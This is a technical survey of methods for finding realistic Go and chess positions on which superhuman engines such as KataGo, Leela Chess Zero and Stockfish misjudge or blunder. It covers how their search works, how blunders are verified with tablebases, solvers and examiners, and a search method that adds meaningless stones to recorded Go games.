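# Finding realistic Go and chess positions on which superhuman engines blunder

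## How Go and chess engines choose a move, and why a strong engine can still blunder

A Go or chess engine is a program that takes a position and returns a move, usually with an estimate of who is winning. Chess engines overtook the best humans around 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Go engines did so in 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol four games to one. The engines of 2026 are far stronger than either, but researchers and players keep finding legal positions that these engines get wrong. Some of these positions could plausibly turn up in an ordinary game, and in some of them an amateur sees the right answer.

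A misjudgement is an engine's wrong evaluation of a position, such as rating a lost position as a near-certain win. A blunder is a move that changes the result under best play, for example from a win to a loss. A misjudgement does not always lead to a blunder, because the same move may be best whoever is winning. The target engine is the one whose mistakes someone is looking for. A position includes the board, the side to move, and any game history that the rules or the engine's input use.

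### The rules that matter

In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on the points of a 19×19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes it from the board. When two groups surround each other, the one with fewer liberties is usually captured first, so a single liberty can determine whether a group of fifty stones is captured.

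A group is alive if its owner can prevent its capture whatever the opponent does. A group usually lives by enclosing two separate empty points, called eyes, because the opponent would have to fill both at once to capture the group. A group is dead if its owner cannot save it. Dead stones often stay on the board for the rest of the game because neither player gains by making moves to capture or save them.

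Territory is the empty area that one side's living stones enclose. A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Human players then agree which stones are dead, remove them and count the score. Programs need a fixed rule instead. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes* (2023), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, describes the rule that KataGo, the leading open-source Go engine, used most in training. Each stone scores for its own colour, and an empty region scores for a colour only if it borders no stone of the other. KataGo's version first removes stones that an algorithm can prove dead. If any other dead stone remains inside a large territory, the empty points around it score for neither side. Whether a pass is a blunder can therefore depend on the scoring rule.

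A chess game can end in a draw when the same position occurs for the third time, or when each side has made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. AlphaZero, the DeepMind system on which most later engines build, treats both draws as automatic, and its network receives a counter for each (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). The counters matter because identical boards can have different values. For example, if the fifty-move count stands at 45, the game will be drawn before a checkmate ten moves away unless a capture or pawn move resets the count first.

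*Neural Networks for Chess* (Klein, 2022) describes a 2008 game in which the engine Rybka, playing White, lost to the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura after avoiding a draw. Rybka had more material, but the position was very closed, and the pawn structure meant that White would lose by trying to force a win. Rybka avoided a draw by repetition because it evaluated White's position as better, and it eventually made a bad move.

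### The network and how it learns

AlphaZero combines a neural network with look-ahead search. The network takes a position s and outputs a vector p and a number v, which Silver and colleagues write as (p, v) = f(s). The vector p gives each legal move a prior probability, a first guess at how good the move is before any look-ahead. The number v estimates the result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Engine builders call this a policy and value network. AlphaZero's input includes the last eight board positions and the current rule counters, so a tester who sets up a position from scratch must also choose a history to feed in.

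The network starts with random weights and learns from games that the engine plays against itself. At every move the engine searches, and the search produces its own distribution over moves, π, in proportion to how often it explored each one. When the game ends, its result z becomes the target for every position along the way. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce

(z − v)² − π·log p

plus a small penalty on large weights. The squared term pulls the value towards the actual result, and the other term pulls the priors towards the moves that the search explored most. A better network makes for a better search, which in turn supplies better targets. AlphaZero went through 44 million games of chess and 21 million of Go in this way, and overtook the 2016 version of Stockfish, the champion chess engine of the day, after four hours of training on several thousand specialised chips.

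The self-play distribution is the set of positions that occur in these games, together with how often each occurs. The engine's own moves produce these positions, so the distribution shifts as the engine improves, and positions that good players avoid become rare.

### Monte Carlo tree search

The look-ahead is Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each pass starts from the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position that the network has not yet evaluated. The network evaluates that position, and the search includes the value in the running average of every move on the path, scored from the point of view of the player who made the move. One pass is a visit, also called a simulation, playout or node in papers.

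At each step down the tree the search takes the move a with the highest score on this rule, which Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, give for AlphaZero:

Q(s,a) + C·P(s,a)·√N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

Q(s,a) is the average value found so far for the move, P(s,a) is the network's prior for it, N(s,a) is the number of visits to it, N(s) is the number of visits to the position, and C sets how much the search explores. The second half of the formula is an exploration bonus, which grows as the search visits other moves and shrinks each time it visits this one. When the search ends, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits, so it can search the right move and still play a different one.

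Suppose the right move has a prior of 0.001 and C is 1.25. After 50 visits to other moves, its bonus is 1.25 × 0.001 × √50, or about 0.009. After 10,000 visits it is 0.125. In Zahavy and colleagues' description, an unvisited move starts with Q at zero, so the bonus is its whole score. If a wrong move with a prior of 0.9 has received nearly all of those 10,000 visits at an average value of 0.3, it scores about 0.31, and the right move is still unvisited. The right move gets its first visit after about 59,000 visits. If the network then wrongly values the resulting position at −0.2, the second visit comes after roughly 640,000. These figures hold C fixed. In AlphaZero, C rises slowly during the search, so these visits come sooner, and engines differ in the value they assume for an unvisited move. But the bonus grows only with the square root of the visits, so doubling it takes four times as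 many. For comparison, AlphaZero trained with 800 visits per move, and CHAI counts KataGo as superhuman at 4,096.

A wrong prior is easier to correct than wrong values, because more visits will eventually overcome the prior. Silver and colleagues argue that the network's errors tend to cancel when the search averages over a large subtree. That is reasonable for errors that differ from one position to the next, but it fails when the cause of the error persists. If the network wrongly treats a group of stones as safe, and the group is still standing in every position the search reaches, then every value has the same error and averaging doesn't remove it.

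### Alpha-beta search and Stockfish

Stockfish instead uses alpha-beta search, which assumes best play by both sides. It values each move by the position that follows the opponent's strongest reply, and applies the same rule at every level of the tree. It saves computation by dropping moves that it can already prove inferior. For example, if one White move guarantees equality and the search finds a winning reply for Black to another, it doesn't need to examine Black's other replies to that move.

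MCTS and alpha-beta respond differently to a single refutation. Suppose MCTS has visited a move 100 times. The first 99 visits returned +0.5, and the last found a reply that wins outright for the opponent, worth −1. The average is still 0.485. It will fall as later visits concentrate on that reply, but this takes time. Alpha-beta would score the move −1 as soon as it found the reply, but this also makes it sensitive to bad evaluations. Silver and colleagues point out that an explicit minimax carries the largest errors up to the root, where averaging would dilute them.

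In the 2017 comparison, AlphaZero also searched much more slowly than Stockfish, examining 80 thousand chess positions a second against Stockfish's 70 million. At the time, Stockfish used an evaluation formula that people had designed and tuned by hand. It has since replaced the formula with a small neural network that takes little computation to update after each move. Klein notes that engines of this kind run on a home computer and can beat Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine in the AlphaZero style.

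Stockfish can overlook moves as well. Silver and colleagues list the shortcuts in the 2016 version, several of which are not guaranteed to be correct. The program searched less deeply the moves that its heuristics ranked as unpromising. It also assumed that having to move is never a disadvantage, except where a simple test suggested zugzwang, a position in which every available move does harm. These shortcuts work in most games, but they can cause Stockfish to miss a quiet move whose point appears only much later.

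### The engines and their strength

Elo ratings measure playing strength, and a lead of 200 points corresponds to an expected score of about 76%. In a 100-game match in 2017, AlphaZero beat Stockfish 8 in 28 games and drew the other 72. AlphaZero remains a research system at DeepMind, where Zahavy and colleagues later trained a new copy that did as well against Stockfish 8 as the published one had.

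KataGo is the usual target among Go engines. The project began at the trading firm Jane Street, whose *Updates and a New Run* reports that a 19-day training run brought KataGo level with ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reconstruction of AlphaZero for Go. According to KataGo's project page, the next run, which ended in June 2020, made it more than 700 Elo stronger and put it well ahead of Leela Zero, another open-source engine of the same family. CHAI rates a later KataGo network, playing without search, at the level of a top-100 European professional. Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo have fallen behind KataGo, though CHAI estimates that the best humans would still struggle to win one game in a hundred against them. Researchers now use them mainly to check whether a failure is specific to KataGo.

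KataGo is still changing quickly. Version 1.17.0, released on 29 July 2026, was the first official release to support transformer networks, which can relate any point on the board directly to any other. Earlier networks were convolutional, meaning they build up their picture of the board from neighbouring points. The main training run began to switch to transformers on 25 August 2026. The current releases are in the 1.18 series, and KaTrain, an interface for playing and reviewing games with KataGo, ships version 1.18.1. Testing is needed to show whether the new networks make the same mistakes as the old ones, but there is some reason to expect that they do. A transformer engine trained by the *Adversarial policies in Go* team, just short of superhuman strength, kept the older engines' weakness with cyclic groups, whose stones form a closed loop around other stones.

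Stockfish 19 is the newest Stockfish, and its developers measure a gain of up to 44 Elo over Stockfish 18, which had gained up to 46 over version 17. Its usual rival has been Leela Chess Zero, which pairs MCTS with a large network. According to *Lc0 Blog Post*, Leela's first transformer roughly matched its best convolutional network, and each of the next three generations improved on the last. The 2025 release notes for Leela's *lc0 v0.32.0* list several interchangeable search methods. Two of them choose a move from the network's priors or values without the usual tree search, which helps distinguish network errors from search errors.

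Stockfish is modestly stronger than Leela. It scored 57.5 out of 100 against Leela in the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship's 28th season, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish dominates TCEC Superfinal, wins the title for the 18th time*. A season later, Leela missed the final and Stockfish beat the engine Reckless for its twelfth title in a row, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. The two engines are less independent than their designs suggest, because Stockfish 19's developers trained its network on hundreds of billions of positions that a strong Leela network had rescored. A systematic error in Leela's values can therefore pass into Stockfish, so their agreement about a strange position is weaker evidence than agreement between independently trained engines would be.

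### Why winning nearly every game is not enough

Training lowers the network's average error over self-play positions, so each kind of position counts in proportion to how often it occurs in self-play. Both z and v lie between −1 and 1, so the squared error on one position is at most 4. Suppose a family of positions makes up one ten-millionth of self-play. Even if the network evaluates all of them exactly backwards, they add at most 0.0000004 to the average error, which a slight improvement on ordinary middlegames would outweigh.

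Match results have the same limitation. If opponents lead an engine into such a family once in a thousand games, losing all of those games lowers its win rate by at most a tenth of a percentage point. There is also plenty of room for such families to exist. A Go board has 3³⁶¹ arrangements of black, white and empty points, about 10¹⁷². Most are illegal, but the 5.4 billion rows of training data in KataGo's current run cover almost none of the legal ones. In all other positions, the engine has to generalise from its training data.

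Self-play can also confirm an error. Suppose again that the network wrongly treats a group as safe. It gives the capturing moves low priors, so the opponent never attacks, the group survives, and the result of the game matches the wrong evaluation. AlphaZero's training partly protects against this by adding random noise to the priors of the current position's moves and choosing the first 30 moves of each game partly at random. But a capture that needs twenty accurate moves in a row is still unlikely to arise by chance.

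KataGo's developers had noticed the pattern early. According to Jane Street's post, training on ordinary games makes an engine very good at ordinary games, but large-scale fights and certain unusual shapes remained known weaknesses of otherwise superhuman Go engines. Zahavy and colleagues tested the explanation more directly in chess. They took 53 positions, many of them fortresses, in which the side with less material holds a draw because the other side cannot break through. A reduced-scale AlphaZero solved 3.64% of them with a million visits each. When the researchers let self-play games start from the same positions, without supplying any solutions, the figure rose to 96.23%. People had composed these positions to fool computers, and the engine had practised on them before the second test, so the result is little guide to how common such failures are. It does suggest that this kind of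 network and search was capable of handling the positions but had lacked the experience.

Ordinary games seldom expose such failures, so finding them takes deliberate effort. Position search means choosing positions directly, for instance by adding irrelevant stones to a Go board, and checking the target engine's answers. It can reach positions that the engine would have avoided by playing well, so someone has to decide whether they are realistic.

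A trained opponent, or adversarial policy, learns to beat one fixed engine by playing whole games against it. Each failure it finds comes with the moves that led to it, but it finds only failures that it can steer the engine into.

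## Deciding which positions are realistic and when the engine is wrong

Before searching for an engine's blunders, a researcher must decide which positions count as realistic and how to establish that the engine is wrong. If the standard for realism is too loose, the results will include many positions that would never arise in a game. An unreliable method for judging moves will count correct moves as blunders and miss real ones.

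### Degrees of realism

The weakest requirement is that the position is legal. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, 2021), a thesis on how well an engine plays chess endings, counts a position as legal if each side has exactly one king, no pawn stands on the first or last rank, and the side to move cannot capture the enemy king. Some positions pass this test although no sequence of moves leads to them. For example, a white bishop cannot get to a1 if there is a white pawn on b2. A bishop can reach a1 only through b2, and the pawn has been there since the start of the game, because white pawns start on the second rank and never move backwards.

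A stricter requirement is therefore that some sequence of moves leads to the position. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a test of how large language models evaluate chess positions, takes some of its boards from games of Atomic chess, a variant with different rules for captures. All of them pass a standard software check for legality, but some may be unreachable in ordinary chess. In Go this requirement excludes almost nothing. Black can place all the black stones while White passes, and White can then place the white stones while Black passes. Any arrangement in which every group has a liberty can arise this way.

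Whether a position is realistic also depends on whether competent players might produce it. This is a matter of degree, but game databases give some idea of what is common. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) found 880,000 occurrences of chess positions with six or fewer pieces in about a million tournament games, excluding those in which the player to move was already lost. Endings of that size are common, although most of the six-piece positions that a program can generate have probably never occurred.

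Closeness to a recorded game is easier to measure, because the tester can count the changes. In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) add one or two stones to positions from Go game records. The new position can be implausible, since a competent player would seldom waste a move on a stone that does nothing, but a strong engine ought to cope with it because an opponent is free to waste a move. An added stone can also change the result by removing a liberty that a group needs.

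A workable compromise is to look for near-natural positions, meaning legal positions that come from a real game, differ only slightly from one that does, or could plausibly arise in ordinary play. The usual sources of test positions meet this standard to different degrees.

- Unaltered positions from recorded games meet it by definition. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, drew 400,000 chess positions from a game database.
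- Small edits keep a position close to a real game, but the added moves may be ones that no good player would choose.
- Symmetry transformations keep the realism of the original where the rules have no preferred direction. A Go board can be rotated or reflected freely. In chess, exchanging the two sides' set-ups works for any position if the castling rights change hands too, but a quarter turn works only without pawns or castling, because pawns move in one direction.
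- Random synthetic boards are usually legal and often implausible. Fluri and colleagues also generated 200,000 chess positions with no pawns and the same four other pieces on each side, a kind of position that is rare in master games.
- Composed puzzles can look natural, but their composers chose them for being difficult. An engine's score on them measures what it can solve, and is a poor guide to how often it fails in games.

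The history that comes with a board also affects realism. *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) ruled out castling and en passant (a pawn capture that depends on the opponent's previous move) and set the fifty-move count to zero in every test position. This makes the results easy to interpret but leaves out positions in which the count matters. Lan and colleagues append their extra stones to the end of the game record, so the engine receives them as the latest moves. An engine whose network takes recent moves as input might respond differently if the same stones had been played a hundred moves earlier, so a careful tester would try both histories.

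### What counts as a blunder

Anderson and colleagues apply the definition of a blunder by comparing true values before and after a move. Write V\*(s) for the true value of position s to the player who is about to move: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Write Q\*(s,a) for the value to the same player after move a. The cost of the move is then

L(s,a) = V\*(s) − Q\*(s,a)

A move's error is 0 if it keeps the result, 1 if it turns a win into a draw or a draw into a loss, and 2 if it turns a win into a loss. A player in a lost position cannot blunder in this sense, so tests usually leave lost positions out.

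An engine's own score is a poor substitute for the true value. As Anderson and colleagues point out, an engine may score one move higher than another when both lead to the same result. A move that lowers the engine's estimated chance of winning from 99% to 90% isn't a blunder if the position is still won. The definition also doesn't account for how hard the game becomes for the opponent. If two moves both draw, but one sets a trap that most opponents fall into, the other still doesn't count as a blunder.

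A chess player can also keep a won position won at every move and still draw under the fifty-move rule. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022), a shorter account of the work in Haque's thesis, counts a move as correct if it keeps the result. It leaves open how often the engine would run into the fifty-move rule.

Their examples from Leela Chess Zero also show that an engine can misjudge a position and still choose the right move. In one ending with a queen on each side, one queen move wins and another only draws. Leela's network valued the position after the winning move at 0.35, far below the true value of 1, but it valued the drawing move at 0.01, so the search still chose the winning move.

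In another ending, two king moves win and a third only draws. The network's values were 0.85 and 0.39 for the winning moves and 0.91 for the drawing move. An engine that evaluates a position by the value of its best-rated move will report 0.91, which is roughly right because the position is won, but it will then play the drawing move. Leela did play it, and its search needed about 12,000 visits to settle on a winning move.

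### Judges that give exact answers

A tablebase is a database that gives the true value (win, loss or draw) of every chess position with few pieces. Its builders start from positions where the game is over and work backwards. They mark a position as a win if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and as a loss if every move leads to a position that the opponent wins. They repeat this step until it produces no new wins or losses, and the remaining positions are draws.

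Free tablebases now cover positions with up to seven pieces, and revoof announced in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete* that anyone could query them on the chess site Lichess. Looking up one position takes little computation, but testing an engine on millions can take weeks. For the two million positions of queen against queen, Haque needed about 36 hours of processor time to look up and store the results, and 30 days to run Leela at four settings.

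Tablebases rarely err, but they may not account for the game's history. Anderson and colleagues note complications with repetition and the fifty-move rule, though these hardly affected their work. The fifty-move rule matters more when a tester gives the engine a position with a high fifty-move count, because a win listed in the tablebase may then be a draw. Some tablebases store distances that account for this rule.

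Outside the tablebases, analysis can sometimes prove that an engine is wrong. A chess player can prove a forced checkmate by answering every defence. For Go, *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) uses a program that solves certain endgames exactly. The program identifies the stones and territory that are already safe and splits the rest of the board into independent local fights. It then works out the value of each fight and combines these values to find the best move. It can handle solutions longer than 60 moves, but only if the fights are independent. Husna and Müller therefore used composed puzzles, some in versions that separate the fights more clearly.

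KataGo version 1.12.4 was tested on 22 of the original puzzles, in which White wins by half a point with perfect play. Its strong network found a winning move in 58.2% of them without search and in 73.6% with 100 visits. On 126 easier positions that arose when the solver played out some of the puzzles perfectly, the rates were 94.3% and 98.3%.

The solver also distinguishes moves that keep the win from moves that are locally best. On 345 positions from simplified versions of one puzzle, KataGo with 100 visits kept the win every time but chose a locally best move in only 73.8%. Its other moves were not blunders, because they kept the win, but a tester who judged by local value would have counted them all as blunders.

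### How often engines blunder in solved chess endings

Haque and colleagues used tablebases to measure how often Leela blunders. With version 0.27, they compared a strong network with a weak one from the same training run, which had received only 60 updates since random play. They tested nine types of endgame with three or four pieces, including the kings, and kept only the 20.7 million positions in which different moves led to different results. In each position, Leela chose one move, either from the network's priors alone or after a search. To make the runs repeatable and the search closer to AlphaZero's, the researchers used a single processing thread and switched off a feature that drops unpromising moves early.

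The strong network made five blunders in the three-piece endings without search and none with 400 visits. The counts below are for the four-piece endings, in which each side has one piece or pawn besides its king.

| Ending | Positions | Blunders without search | With 400 visits | With 1,600 visits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Queen against queen | 2,055,004 | 3,075 | 36 | 6 |
| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 4,011 | 46 | 1 |
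| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 252 | 0 | 0 |
| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 20,884 | 423 | 52 |
| Pawn against queen | 4,320,585 | 6,132 | 13 | 4 |
| Pawn against rook | 5,514,997 | 13,227 | 196 | 26 |

Across the four-piece endings, Leela's strong network blundered in 0.23% of positions without search, about one in 29,000 with 400 visits, and about one in 232,000 with 1,600 visits. The weak network blundered in 10% of positions without search and 0.8% with 400 visits.

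The test counts every legal position once, however unlikely players are to reach it, so these are not error rates for games. The averages also hide considerable variation. In queen against rook, the strong network without search made a move that worsened the result in 2% of the drawn positions but only 0.15% of the won ones. Draws make up only 3.4% of the positions in that ending.

Haque and colleagues also grouped positions by their distance from checkmate, and found that the network alone did worst at distances where the ending contains few positions. This fits the idea that a network is weakest on the kinds of positions it has trained on least, but the evidence is indirect because they counted positions in the tablebase, not in Leela's training games.

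Sadmine and colleagues later compared Leela 0.29 with Stockfish 15.1 on endings of three to five pieces, using a 1% sample of the five-piece positions. Without search, Leela blundered in 1.32% of winning positions and 1.07% of drawn ones, compared with 1.47% and 1.67% for Stockfish. A search of 400 positions removed most of the mistakes in the four sets where they tried it. To make the comparison fair, they set both engines to a rating of 2850, the highest setting Stockfish offered. This may have handicapped Stockfish, because its reduced skill levels sometimes choose weaker moves, as Haque notes.

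Some of these mistakes would be obvious to an amateur. When White has a queen and a rook against a single pawn, a human player usually takes the pawn if it is under attack. Stockfish without search blundered in 2,388 winning positions of this type. The pawn was under attack in 87% of them, compared with 57.5% of the positions it played correctly. But in practice Stockfish always searches, so these positions are better evidence about its network than about the full engine.

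Search does not remove every error as the number of pieces grows. Husna and Müller report that some difficult five-piece endings were far too hard for Leela, even with its strongest network and a deep search. These results may not hold for the engines of 2026, because Haque and colleagues tested a network from 2021, and Stockfish 15.1 is four major versions behind Stockfish 19.

### Judges that can be wrong

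Exact methods are infeasible for most chess middlegames and nearly all Go positions, so researchers usually check the target engine's answer with an examiner, a stronger or better-informed engine. How strong the examiner must be depends on the target. *Beyond Accuracy* uses Stockfish at depth 10 to evaluate language models, but a search that shallow would be unreliable for evaluating Leela.

The simplest examiner is the target engine itself with more visits. Leela's tablebase results let us estimate how well that works. In the four-piece endings, Leela blundered 714 times at 400 visits and 89 times at 1,600. Haque found that when a deeper search goes wrong, the shallower ones usually do too. A researcher without tablebases who used the 1,600-visit search to check the 400-visit search could therefore have missed up to one blunder in eight, because both searches would have made the same mistake.

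More visits can also make an answer worse. In one of Haque and colleagues' endings, Leela's network favoured a winning pawn move, but every search they tried up to 1,600 visits switched to a king move that only draws. From 2,700 visits on, the search chose the pawn move. An examiner with 1,600 visits would have rated the winning move below the drawing one.

The examples from Go are worse. Husna and Müller increased KataGo's search in ten steps from 100 visits to 102,400, and the strong network's success rate rose and then fell. In one puzzle with a single winning move, KataGo still chose a losing move after more than 200,000 visits, and its estimated chance of winning stayed below 40% for every move. In another, it found a winning move after about 1,600 visits but switched to a losing one in a longer search. Half a point decides these puzzles, so such failures are probably less common in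 ordinary positions. But they show that an examiner with a thousand times the target's visits can make the same mistake.

A judge's independent errors cause false alarms, which matter more as the target engine improves. In queen against queen, Leela at 400 visits blundered in 36 of 2,055,004 positions. A judge that erred in one position in 10,000, independently of Leela, would produce about 205 false alarms on the same set, so most of the reported blunders would be the judge's own mistakes. A second check of each reported blunder is therefore more important when the target engine rarely blunders.

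An engine with a different design and separate training data is a better examiner than a longer search by the target. Stockfish and Leela are only partly independent, because Stockfish trains on positions that Leela has scored. A tester can also give the examiner extra information. Lan and colleagues make theirs consider the best move from the original game position, in case the added stones made it overlook that move. The examiner's verdict is still evidence, not proof. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this in *CheatBench* about their 20 Go positions, which they validated by repeating KataGo searches and replaying the reference moves.

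Another way to test an engine's answer is to play the position out, but the result depends heavily on the opponent. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) describes a small network, built from hand-derived rules, that tries to checkmate a lone king with a king and rook. It succeeded from 61.79% of positions against one optimal defender, but it could force checkmate against every possible defence from only 8.66%. Even an optimal defender follows only one of the available lines, and a different reply may lead to a position the network handles badly.

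A loss in a played-out game is also hard to trace to a particular move. Husna and Müller let KataGo, at 500 visits per move, play against their exact solver, and KataGo kept the win in 90.8% of the games that started from the 126-position set. Each of the other games must contain a blunder, because KataGo started from a winning position, but the result alone doesn't show which move it was. If the opponent is another copy of the target, it may not punish the mistake.

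Consistency checks can find an engine's errors without a stronger player. They compare the engine's answers on positions whose true values must agree, such as a chess position and its mirror image. Fluri and colleagues explain that a large difference proves that at least one answer is wrong, but not which. Each extra position requires one more evaluation. The method misses any error that the engine makes equally on both positions. A failed check also shows only that the engine misjudged a position, so the tester still has to find out whether the engine's move loses anything.

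Human verifiers are much weaker than the engines, but they don't share the engines' training. They are most useful when someone can show them the mistake in a few moves, such as a capture that the opponent cannot prevent. Amateurs confirmed 90% of the examples that Lan and colleagues gave them. But people are slow and expensive, and they can confirm only what they can follow, so relying on them favors simple failures. They also make mistakes, and Anderson and colleagues note that even the best players have a non-trivial error rate in chess positions with six or fewer pieces. A verifier who already knows which move is supposed to be wrong may also agree too readily.

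The table below pairs each kind of test position with the judge that suits it best.

| Type of position | Suitable judge | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Chess with up to seven pieces, from any source | Tablebase | The fifty-move count or a repetition changes the result |
| Go endgame with independent local fights | Exact solver | The fights affect one another after all |
| Unaltered game position with many pieces or stones | Independently trained examiner, then analysis of every defence where the line is short | Examiner and target share a blind spot |
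| Game position with a small edit | Examiner that also considers the best move from the original, then a human verifier | The edit has changed the true value |
| Position and its symmetric copy | Consistency check | The engine makes the same error on both boards |
| Random synthetic chess board with more than seven pieces | Consistency check, then an independently trained examiner | The error is real but the position would never occur |
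| Composed puzzle | Exact solver, or the composer's solution checked against every defence | The published solution contains a mistake |

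## Searching Go positions by adding stones that change nothing

Lan and colleagues add one or two stones to recorded Go positions, which are meant not to change who is winning. Their program then checks whether the target engine's evaluation or move becomes much worse. If the stones change nothing, the right move in the original position is still right, and even an amateur can use it to recognise the mistake.

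One example comes from a game that AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's Go-only predecessor, played against itself. Black can kill a number of white stones by playing at E1, and KataGo finds this move with 50 visits. When the search program adds stones at B19 and P1, two points on the edge of the board, KataGo plays E11 instead. That saves four black stones but gives up the much larger gain at E1. The prior that KataGo's network gives E1 in the altered position is too small for 50 visits to overcome.

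### Which stones count as changing nothing

The program treats a position s as the list of moves that led to it, and appends two more moves to get the altered position s′. In the one-stone version, one player places a stone and the other passes. In the two-stone version, each player places a stone. Either way, the same player is to move in s and s′.

These positions are less realistic than they may sound, because an opponent can't produce them just by wasting a move. The target's side must also have passed or placed a useless stone. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they have no systematic way to guide an engine into the positions they find.

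To check that the added stones change nothing, the program relies on an examiner: KataGo's 40-block network (a large network for its time) with 800 visits. V(s) is the examiner's estimate of the chance that the player to move will win, from 0 to 1. The altered position must satisfy

|V(s) − V(s′)| ≤ η_eq, with η_eq = 0.1

This is not strict enough for two stones, because two valuable moves can cancel out. For example, Black's stone might save one large group while White's saves another of the same size. The program therefore tests each stone separately. Let F(s,a) be the position after one side plays a and the other side passes, with the original player to move again. A stone counts as meaningless, in the paper's term, if

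|V(s) − V(F(s,a))| ≤ 0.1

The stone is worth about as much as a pass. It may still gain a few points, because a small gain hardly affects the chance of winning once one side is well ahead. In one published example, the added stone captures an enemy stone, but the capture is too small to affect the result.

The program also places stones only in settled territory. KataGo's network predicts the owner of every point on a scale from −1 for White to 1 for Black, and the program uses only points below −0.8 or above 0.8. A stone in either side's settled territory usually wastes a turn, and people can see this quickly.

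The examiner can go wrong on s′ too, especially when the target is also KataGo. As a hint, the program plays the examiner's best move from the original position, a\*, in the altered one, and uses the larger of two estimates:

max( V(s′), 1 − V(s′ after a\*) )

The examiner's value is subtracted from 1 because the opponent is to move after a\*. Suppose the examiner rates s′ at 0.30 because it overlooks a\*. Once the program plays a\*, the examiner gives the opponent a 0.10 chance of winning, so the corrected value is 0.90. Because the program plays a\* for the examiner, it can find errors even when the target and the examiner are the same engine.

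The hint can only raise the estimate for the player to move. If an added stone gives the opponent a strong reply that the examiner misses, the examiner will still rate the position too highly for that player. The program could then record an error even though the target was right to change its evaluation.

### What counts as a failure

The program looks for two kinds of failure, which Lan and colleagues call value attacks and policy attacks. A value attack looks for a misjudgement. If v(s) is the target's own estimate of the chance of winning, the attack succeeds when

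|v(s) − V(s)| ≤ 0.15 and |v(s′) − V(s′)| ≥ η_adv

The first condition requires the target to be roughly right about the original position, and the second requires it to be badly wrong about the altered one. Most experiments set η_adv to 0.5 or 0.7. A gap of 0.5 is enough to put the two estimates on opposite sides of an even game.

A policy attack looks for a blunder. Let a be the target's move in the original position and a′ its move in the altered one, and let Q be the examiner's estimate of the player's chance of winning after a given move. The attack succeeds when

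|Q(s,a) − V(s)| ≤ 0.15 and |Q(s′,a′) − V(s′)| ≥ η_adv

A different move therefore counts as a failure only if it is also a serious mistake. Two further conditions make the mistake easier for a person to check. The original move a must still be good in the altered position, and the new move a′ must also be bad in the original one. The person can then compare the same two moves on both boards.

### How the program searches a game

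Checking every possibility with the examiner would take too long. A game has about 300 positions, with an average of about 150 legal moves each. Testing each added stone on its own with an 800-visit search would take 300 × 150 × 800, or 36 million, network evaluations. There are far more pairs of stones to test. After the program removes stones that matter and positions that are hard for the examiner's network, an average game still has about 600,000 altered positions. Searching each with 800 visits would take 480 million evaluations.

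The program reduces this cost as follows.

1. It starts at the end of the game and works backwards. It skips positions that the target already gets wrong. In a policy attack, it also skips positions in which the player to move has less than an η_adv chance of winning, because no move could lose that much.
2. In each remaining position, it lists the stones that change nothing.
3. It adds these stones and runs the target on each altered position.
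4. It runs the examiner on an altered position only if the target's answer passes a cheap filter.
5. It stops at the first success. If one stone never succeeds anywhere in the game, it tries two.

Working backwards lets the program reuse results it has already computed. A stone that matters late in the game will usually matter earlier too, because the area it affects was still open then. Lan and colleagues prove this assuming that the order of the moves doesn't affect the position, that the last move played was the best one with or without the extra stone, and that an extra stone never hurts its owner. The best move leaves the value of the position unchanged, so any gain from the extra stone was already available one move earlier.

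Real games break the second assumption whenever someone makes a mistake. Suppose Black blunders at move 200 and leaves a group that needs one more stone to live. An extra stone there matters after the blunder but not before it. A program that never rechecked would wrongly exclude this stone from all earlier positions. It would miss some candidates, but it wouldn't report false successes. The published pseudocode partly avoids the problem by quickly evaluating each stone at every step and consulting the full examiner again if the result contradicts the earlier one.

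The filter in step 4 saves even more. Before running the examiner on s′, the program compares the target's new estimate with the value that the examiner has already computed for s. By the triangle inequality, every successful value attack must satisfy

|v(s′) − V(s)| ≥ |v(s′) − V(s′)| − |V(s) − V(s′)| ≥ η_adv − η_eq

With η_adv = 0.7 and η_eq = 0.1, the gap must be at least 0.6. Suppose the examiner rates the original position at V(s) = 0.85 and the target rates it about the same, but the target rates the altered position at v(s′) = 0.20. The gap is 0.65, so the candidate passes the filter and the program runs the examiner on s′.

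- If the examiner returns V(s′) = 0.92, the attack succeeds. The two positions differ by only 0.07 in value, which is within the limit of 0.1, and the target is wrong by 0.72.
- If the examiner returns V(s′) = 0.80, the attack fails. The positions are still equivalent, but the target is wrong by only 0.60.

If the target had rated the altered position at 0.30, the gap would have been 0.55 and the program would have dropped the candidate immediately. This rule discards no successful attacks, because V(s′) could be at most 0.95, so the target's error could be at most 0.65. Lan and colleagues report that the filter removes more than 99% of altered positions. For policy attacks, the program first checks whether the target's new move would be bad on the original board, which a successful attack requires anyway.

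They compare the cost with that of a brute-force search, which would run the examiner on every position that the target evaluates. If the target evaluates n_t positions and the examiner searches n_e positions with 800 visits each, the speed-up is approximately

(n_t × 800) / (n_t + n_e × 800)

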